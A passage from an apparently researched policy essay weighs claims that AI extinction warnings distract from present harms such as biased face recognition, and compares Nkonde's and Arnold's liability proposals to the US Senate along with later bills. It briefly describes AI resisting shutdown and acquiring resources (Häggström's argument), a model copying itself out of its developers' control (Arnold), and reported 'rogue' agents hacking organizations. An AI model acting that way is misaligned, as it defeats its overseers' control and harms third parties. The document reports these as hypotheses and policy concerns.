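7. Transparent and explainable systems, copyright and other intellectual property
8. Protection against the risks of AI
9. National security

Only the eighth forum was mainly about catastrophic risk. *2023's most pleasant surprise* (Lazzaro, 2023) gives its subject as "doomsday scenarios". The count rises to three at most if it includes the forum on national security, which can cover AI-assisted weapons, and the general opening session. Five forums, on topics from the workforce to copyright, dealt mostly with effects that people could already see or expected soon.

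So extinction did not take over the program. The count can't show much more, because a title doesn't reveal what people said in the room, who influenced the senators or which session shaped later bills. The count also doesn't show what the Senate would have done without the warnings. The eighth forum might have covered discrimination, which had no forum of its own. Or there might have been fewer forums, since the group names "potential doomsday scenarios" among the risks that led it to form.

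The first set of recommendations in the policy roadmap that came out of the forums is about innovation, for which the senators asked for at least $32 billion a year, not counting defense. On bias, they acknowledged that "some have concerns" about unequal effects and encouraged committees to explore them. Critics have reason to be frustrated with that. But if present harms were neglected here, promotion of the industry seems to be at least as much the reason as fear of extinction. This weakens the premise that attention freed from extinction would go to present harms.

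### Who bears the present harms

The premise about Black and other marginalized people has the best support of the four, especially for face recognition. Buolamwini named Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant when Detroit police arrested her after software misidentified her. Three years earlier, the same department had arrested Robert Williams in front of his two young daughters. In December 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission banned the pharmacy chain Rite Aid for five years from using face recognition. Lazzaro reports that the chain's system had repeatedly flagged innocent customers, especially women and people of color, as shoplifters, and that employees had followed, searched and accused them.

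Some of the harms on the critics' lists, such as copyright disputes and the automation of office work, also hurt many people who are neither poor nor marginalized. And human extinction would kill Black people along with everyone else, so concern for them is a reason to ask how likely it is.

### Whether extinction is too speculative to discuss

Many critics would say that extinction from AI is not likely at all. If they are right, any time spent on it is wasted, and the claim that it distracts from present harms becomes much easier to defend. Häggström agrees that this would follow, and regards whether the risk is real as the core issue between the AI ethics and AI safety camps.

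Häggström's own argument has three steps. First, a machine could be far better than humans at whatever it takes to gain control, because evolution produced human intelligence by a crude search that is unlikely to have reached the maximum. Second, such a machine may come soon. Third, it may pursue goals that conflict with human welfare unless its makers take great care. He bases the third step on the claims that a very intelligent system could have almost any goal, and that almost any goal would give it a motive to avoid being switched off and to acquire resources, but he admits that this step is "not literally proven".

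Sceptics in 2023 could attack the first two steps by citing the limits of the models of the day. Hanna and Bender wrote that language models have no understanding of text, "let alone the ability to reason", and Goudarzi wrote that they weren't very good at innovating. By late 2026 these objections looked weak, because AI systems had proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. Philosophers may dispute whether this counts as understanding, but it is hard to call it anything other than reasoning. The proofs are much weaker evidence about goals, because a system can prove theorems without wanting anything. The sceptics' strongest objection is now to the step from great ability to a harmful purpose.

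El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, challenges two publications of that year that treat catastrophe as almost certain, *AI 2027* and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Both depend on a chain of events in which AI improves itself explosively, becomes superintelligent and turns out lethally misaligned. El Louadi questions each step, which is a strong reply to near-certainty because the probabilities multiply. Someone who gave each of the three events a 30% chance, assuming the earlier ones had happened, would put the whole chain at just under 3%, though that is still a frightening chance of everyone dying.

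Expert opinion doesn't settle the matter either. Hoes and Gilardi mention an older survey of machine-learning researchers in which the median respondent gave a 5% chance of outcomes as bad as extinction. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts chose the three of 24 risks that concerned them most for 2025 to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8%, followed by concentration of power with 23.5%, disinformation with 22.1%, and loss of a shared reality and dangerous AI capabilities with 21.6% each. Random picks would have given each risk 12.5%, so even the top risk got only about twice that. The experts were asked about their concerns over five years, not the odds of extinction, so the results can't confirm or refute the warnings. Two of the dangers that Gebru and her co-authors listed in 2023, concentrated power and synthetic media, look very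 much like risks near the top of the ranking.

The philosopher Huw Price (2024), in *Big bang, low bar*, argues that even an improbable danger can deserve discussion, because the worse the possible outcome, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. His rough standard is commercial flying, which has about one serious accident in ten million flights, and he says a threat to the whole species should be at least that unlikely before it is ignored. One objection is that anyone could then demand attention by inventing a big enough disaster. Price replies that the warnings about AI come from leading scientists in the field and that their estimates of the risk are far from tiny. On this view, the *Nature* editors needed extraordinary confidence to dismiss the risk, and he doubts that they had the expertise to justify it.

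His argument works against the demand to stop talking about extinction. It is less useful for dividing up a budget, where urgency counts as well as size. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) raised urgency against the extinction statement. It argued that if the signatories believed existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the executives among them should have shut down their data centers, and if they didn't believe it, other dangers were more pressing. The second half of this argument has weakened as forecasts have shortened. Häggström notes that a leading estimate from 2020 put transformative AI about three decades away, while by 2024 many forecasts were under ten years. Still, a senator could fully accept Price's rule and spend most of the week on false arrests, because they are happening now and the Senate already knows several ways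 to prevent them.

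## Two proposals to the US Senate on who should answer for AI harm

The sixth of the Senate's nine AI Insight Forums, held on November 8, 2023, covered privacy and liability (the legal responsibility to pay for harm caused by a product or action). In the *Senator Schumer Opening Statement* (2023), Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, set aside an hour for each. Nkonde gave a statement, as did Mackenzie Arnold, head of strategy at what is now the Institute for Law & AI, a research group focused on advanced AI.

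Nkonde started from harms that people already suffer, while Arnold gave most attention to disasters that had not happened. Both advised the same senators on the same subject, so comparing their statements can help show whether the two concerns lead to different laws, although two people can't represent both camps.

### Nkonde's three product defects

American law recognizes three kinds of product defect: a dangerous design, an error in manufacturing, and marketing without proper instructions or warnings. In *AI for the People Remarks on AI Liability*, Nkonde matches each with a way that AI companies invade people's privacy.

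Her main argument concerns design defects, which she says the injured person has to prove in 47 states. Someone who falls off a broken ladder can bring the ladder to court, but people can't look inside an AI system. Nkonde asks how they would know when or how a company had taken their data. She therefore wants companies to carry out impact assessments of systems used in high-stakes decisions while still testing them, as the Algorithmic Accountability Act would require. Regulators could then find privacy breaches and unequal effects before release.

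Congress would also pay for a new class of civil servants to interpret the assessments. Products would have to meet federal standards "before being given permission to enter the US", which goes further than the bill. The bill would require companies to test and report, but not to wait for approval.

Lawyers normally use the second term, manufacturing defect, for an item that was made incorrectly, such as a cracked bottle. Nkonde stretches it to cover companies that gather more data than they need to make a product and sell the surplus. Her example is Fog Data Science, which buys location data from people's smartphones and sells police forces a subscription to it. Officers can search this huge database to see where people have been. Nkonde suggests that this amounts to a warrantless search, which would violate the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, and compares it to New York's stop-and-frisk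 policy, which a federal judge ruled against in 2013.

A lawsuit over a defective product would be little use here. The people in Fog's database bought nothing from the company and probably don't know they are in it, and the product does what its makers intended. Nkonde instead proposes data minimization, a rule she takes from the American Data Privacy and Protection Act of 2022, under which companies may collect only the information they need. Nobody would then have to prove what happened to the excess data, because companies would never have collected it. The example is only loosely about AI, though, because a company could run the same business with an ordinary database.

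The marketing defect is a failure to warn. Nkonde objects that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on material from the internet, including personal information and copyrighted works, without the knowledge or permission of the people concerned. Customers may assume that they have full rights to what they bought. She wants developers to get permission for their training data, and cites the Supreme Court's 2023 ruling against the Andy Warhol Foundation over a portrait of Prince based on Lynn Goldsmith's photograph. That ruling is narrower than she suggests, because the Court decided only that one of the four fair use factors counted against the foundation when it licensed the portrait to a magazine. Nkonde acknowledges that nobody had yet won such a case over an AI product.

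Although Nkonde's statement is about liability, it contains little about lawsuits. She wants to take the burden of proof off the consumer, but she doesn't propose changing what a court requires. Her rules would prevent harm so that fewer people needed to go to court.

She asks for civil servants who can create "federal standards around AI safety". Just before that, she says an assessment should cover how easily someone could compromise the system, whether it complies with discrimination law, and whether companies should encrypt sensitive data such as health records. Safety in this sense includes security, privacy and civil rights. She does not mention extinction or loss of control.

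### Arnold's four problems

Arnold (2023), in *AI Insight Forum*, expects existing law to work well in some respects but concentrates on four problems it may not handle well. The first is crime. If somebody uses an AI system to attack a power grid, the attacker is liable but may have no money. A court may also decide that the attacker's deliberate act breaks the chain of causation back to the developer. Arnold proposes strict liability, under which victims don't have to prove that anyone was careless. Developers and some of the companies that deploy their systems would be strictly liable for attacks on critical infrastructure and for harm from biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons. Developers would also have to test for capabilities that criminals could misuse, and build in safeguards that are hard to remove.

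Arnold also considers strict liability for harm done with stolen models, but notes that a company could escape it by publishing its model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because public weights can't be stolen. Extending the rule to published weights would burden open-source developers, whom Arnold regards as a major source of innovation. As a compromise, Arnold suggests covering only the largest developers or letting companies apply for protection, but admits that the balance will be difficult.

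The second problem is that models can do things nobody expected, and courts may excuse a developer who could not have foreseen the harm. Arnold would make a developer's duty depend on whether anyone could repair the damage. Developers would have to take more precautions against harms that are hard to contain, such as a disrupted financial system or an uncontrolled model. The law would reward them for finding and fixing other harms quickly. Arnold calls "The model did it" an "untenable defense" and would hold developers strictly liable if a model copied itself out of their control or pursued goals of its own.

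Arnold's third problem is how to divide the cost among several companies. A hospital might buy a diagnostic tool from a small firm that built it on a large developer's model. An injured patient can't tell whose mistake caused the harm. Under joint and several liability, which Arnold recommends, the patient could recover the full amount from any responsible company and leave the companies to divide the cost among themselves. Arnold would also limit contracts that let wealthy developers pass the cost to smaller firms, and would have Congress declare that AI systems are products.

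The last problem is that federal law might block lawsuits under state law. Arnold asks that any new federal legislation include a savings clause, which preserves people's existing rights under state law. Arnold also wants Congress to make clear that generative AI gets no protection from Section 230, the law that shields websites from liability for what their users post.

Arnold does not mention extinction either, and says nothing about racial discrimination.

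### The two statements compared

| | Nkonde | Arnold |
|---|---|---|
| Harm feared | Loss of privacy, discrimination, use of people's data and work without permission | Weapons, attacks on infrastructure, models acting without human control, and other injuries |
| Who must prove what | Companies assess their products, so that consumers don't have to discover and prove the harm | For the worst harms, victims prove the harm and its cause, but not carelessness |
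| When the duty applies | During testing, before release | Mainly before release for harms that are hard to repair, and mainly afterwards for others |
| Who enforces it | Federal civil servants | Courts, with an agency to update the testing duties |

Arnold, who worries about irreversible disasters, proposes many duties before release but no permit, and gives the courts a central role. Nkonde, who worries about identifiable victims, wants products to meet a federal standard before they enter the market. One might expect roughly the reverse, with Arnold asking for government approval in advance and Nkonde for better lawsuits. Part of the reason for the difference is that people often can't tell they are suffering the harms Nkonde describes, whereas they would notice a poisoned water supply.

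### A biased hiring system and a dangerous weapon

Suppose a company sells software that screens job applications. Among equally qualified people, it passes 60% of white applicants and 30% of Black applicants. No rejected applicant could see this pattern, but the company could find it by running old applications through the software before selling it. Under Nkonde's scheme, the company would have to test for such disparities, and officials would check the results against discrimination law. Her limits on data might also stop the company from using personal details unrelated to the job. Those limits would need an exception for testing, because testers can't compare rejection rates by race unless they know or estimate the applicants' race.

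Arnold's proposals would help more after the software is in use. An applicant who discovered the problem could sue the employer, the software company or the developer of the underlying model for the full loss, and the developer would be less able to shift the cost to the others. The applicant would still have to prove discrimination, because hiring is not on Arnold's list for strict liability. Declaring the software a product would add little, since product liability mostly covers physical injury and property damage rather than lost jobs. Because a court can award money for a lost job, this would be a harm to detect and fix under Arnold's rule about timing. Nkonde would probably reply that people can't seek a remedy for a rejection they don't know was unfair.

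Suppose a general-purpose model gives someone the help they need to make a biological weapon. Arnold's proposals fit this case closely. They would require the developer to test for this capability and install safeguards before release. If the safeguards failed, the developer would owe compensation even if it had been careful and even though a criminal made the weapon. But a large attack could cost more than any company owns, so liability is a weaker deterrent for the worst harms. In such cases, the duties before release matter more than liability.

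Nkonde's scheme might not cover the weapon at all. Her assessments are for systems used in high-stakes decisions about people, and a model that answers questions about viruses doesn't make such decisions. Requiring permission for training data wouldn't help much either, since a developer could license the relevant scientific papers. Her question about how easily someone could compromise a system comes closest to covering it. The officials she wants could also write a standard for dangerous capabilities, but she doesn't ask them to.

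Both statements therefore lead to testing before release, but the tests look for different harms. Staff comparing applicants' rejection rates and a biologist checking whether a model can help design a pathogen would each miss the problem the other is looking for.

### What became of the two bills

Neither of the bills that Nkonde offered as models has become law. Democrats reintroduced the Algorithmic Accountability Act in the Senate in June 2025 and in the House that September. The decisions it would cover include those about education, employment, health care, housing and finances, according to EPIC (2025), a privacy group that supports the bill. Companies with more than $50 million in revenue would have to test their systems before and after launch and report to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), according to *H.R. 5511*, a summary by the bill tracker Legisletter. State attorneys general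 could sue over violations, and states could keep their own laws, as BillTrack50 notes.

All 31 House sponsors are Democrats, and LegiScan's *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2025* lists no action there since the bill was referred to committee. The Senate version has eight sponsors, all from the Democratic side, and LegiScan lists no action after its referral either. Both versions will lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027 unless it passes them first.

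The American Data Privacy and Protection Act came much closer. According to Kerry's *Springtime in Washington means it's time for another round* (2026), a House committee approved it 53 to 2 in July 2022. Speaker Nancy Pelosi then declined to bring it to the floor because California's leaders objected that it would override some state law. The bill would have allowed companies to collect, use and share only the data necessary for a product or service, or for listed purposes such as security. It would also have prohibited discrimination in the use of personal data and given individuals a limited right to sue.

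The civil rights provision helped unite 48 groups behind the bill. In 2024 a successor started with a similar provision, but the committee's Republican chair dropped it after objections from her own side, and many groups withdrew their support. The bill collapsed before the full committee voted. The Republican SECURE Data Act of 2026 gives individuals no right to sue. It bans discrimination that violates federal civil rights law, but the FTC could not enforce that ban. The act also limits companies to data relevant to the purposes they disclose. As Kerry points out, they could satisfy this with the catchall wording of an ordinary privacy policy, which would do little to reduce the surplus data that worries Nkonde.

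By September 2026, a federal privacy law looked very unlikely that year. In Quinlan (2026), *Federal privacy law highly unlikely in 2026*, Cobun Zweifel-Keegan of the privacy organization IAPP gives several reasons, including the shortage of legislative days, the lack of a bipartisan bill with momentum, and competing priorities such as "catastrophic AI risk". The mention of AI risk lends some support to the distraction claim, but it was only one of several reasons, and a lawyer in the same article says that the economy, immigration and national security push privacy aside.

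### Liability in Congress since 2023

Arnold's wish to have AI treated as a product has gained some support. Lanphear (2025), a product liability lawyer, writes that most American courts still don't count electronic data as a product under strict liability. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025, which would change that for AI systems and let victims sue in federal court. According to PolicyRisk's *AI LEAD Act*, a claimant would still have to prove a fault such as careless design, inadequate warnings or an unreasonably dangerous defect. Much of the difficulty Nkonde described would therefore remain.

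The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims To Sue AI Companies* lists endorsers including trial lawyers, children's groups and Encode AI, which also campaigns on catastrophic risk. None of the groups that had endorsed the Algorithmic Accountability Act ten days earlier, including AI for the People, is on the list. This suggests that impact assessments and product liability still had separate supporters, though it doesn't show that the groups disagreed, since groups often endorse only what a sponsor asks them to.

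Arnold wrote in 2023 that AI systems did not yet act autonomously. By the fall of 2026, AI companies had disclosed several incidents in which their models hacked other organizations, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). At the hearing covered in that article, the law professor Paul Ohm urged Congress to make developers strictly liable. Hawley proposed a weaker standard, liability for reckless design. The Trump administration also favored lawsuits over new rules, but Stanciuc's *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (2026) reports that experts doubted that existing law covers rogue agents.

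Another group of senators considered letting the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). Nkonde's idea was that companies should bear the burden of proof, and this proposal would apply it to the dangers that worried Arnold. But Arnold had also asked Congress to preserve people's remedies under state law, and the draft would override state AI laws, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026).

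Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November midterms and plan bills on independent testing, consumer protection and liability once they take control in January, according to EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026).

### Shared remedies and the meaning of "safety"

In *Views on AI aren't binary*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) argue that the two camps have more in common than their quarrel suggests. Both distrust the companies' commitment to responsibility, want stronger regulation and stress the need for impact assessments. But the camps disagree about loss of control and tend to differ in values. People in AI safety often try to protect the greatest number, including future generations, while people in AI ethics prioritize those already worst off. Bristow and colleagues think institutions can handle these differences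 by giving separate teams responsibility for separate dangers.

They also criticize using the word "safety" only for extinction, because a biased policing system is a safety problem for the people it affects. Amba Kak, executive director of the AI Now Institute, had raised this at Britain's AI Safety Summit, six days before the Senate forum. Kak (2023), in *Remarks from AI Now ED Amba Kak*, asked how governments define safety "and crucially, safety for whom". She wanted tests of future models to have enforceable consequences, and said companies should have to show that they had dealt with a system's risks and complied with existing law before releasing it widely. She also asked what would happen to systems already on the market. Nkonde's standards would meet much of what Kak asked for. Arnold's would meet the part about consequences, though a company could pass Arnold's weapons tests and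 still sell a biased product.

Seth Lazar, Jeremy Howard and Arvind Narayanan make a practical argument for common ground in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* They want institutions that reduce existing risks and can also respond to new ones, and they doubt that a society that neglects current harms would manage future ones. Their argument is plausible for general powers, because an agency that can demand a company's records, require incident reports and order a product off the market could use those powers against a biased system or a dangerous one. It is less convincing for expertise, because years of auditing hiring software would not teach an agency to test whether an AI system could help someone make a bioweapon.

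Critics can reply that people who agree on "testing" or "regulation" may still disagree about what to test for, and recent bills lend this some support. In June 2026 the representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft that would require large developers to address catastrophic risks and bar states for three years from enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. The consumer group Public Citizen called it "disastrous" in *Obernolte-Trahan Bill Strips States Authority to Protect Consumers, Workers, and Children* (2026). The sponsors then narrowed the limits on state law. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, Arnold's organization, praised the revised version as "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced", in a press release carried by Capitol Releases. Public Citizen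 was criticizing the earlier text, so the two verdicts don't directly contradict each other. But Public Citizen judged the bill by how well it protects consumers, workers and children, while Bullock judged it on "AI safety", which in this bill mainly means preventing catastrophe.

A law can cover both kinds of harm. Hawley and Richard Blumenthal have proposed that the Department of Energy test advanced AI for the risk of "adverse AI incidents". Roll Call reports that these could include loss of control, the use of a system as a weapon, and "a significant erosion of civil liberties". The department would still have to decide how many testers to assign to each kind of harm.
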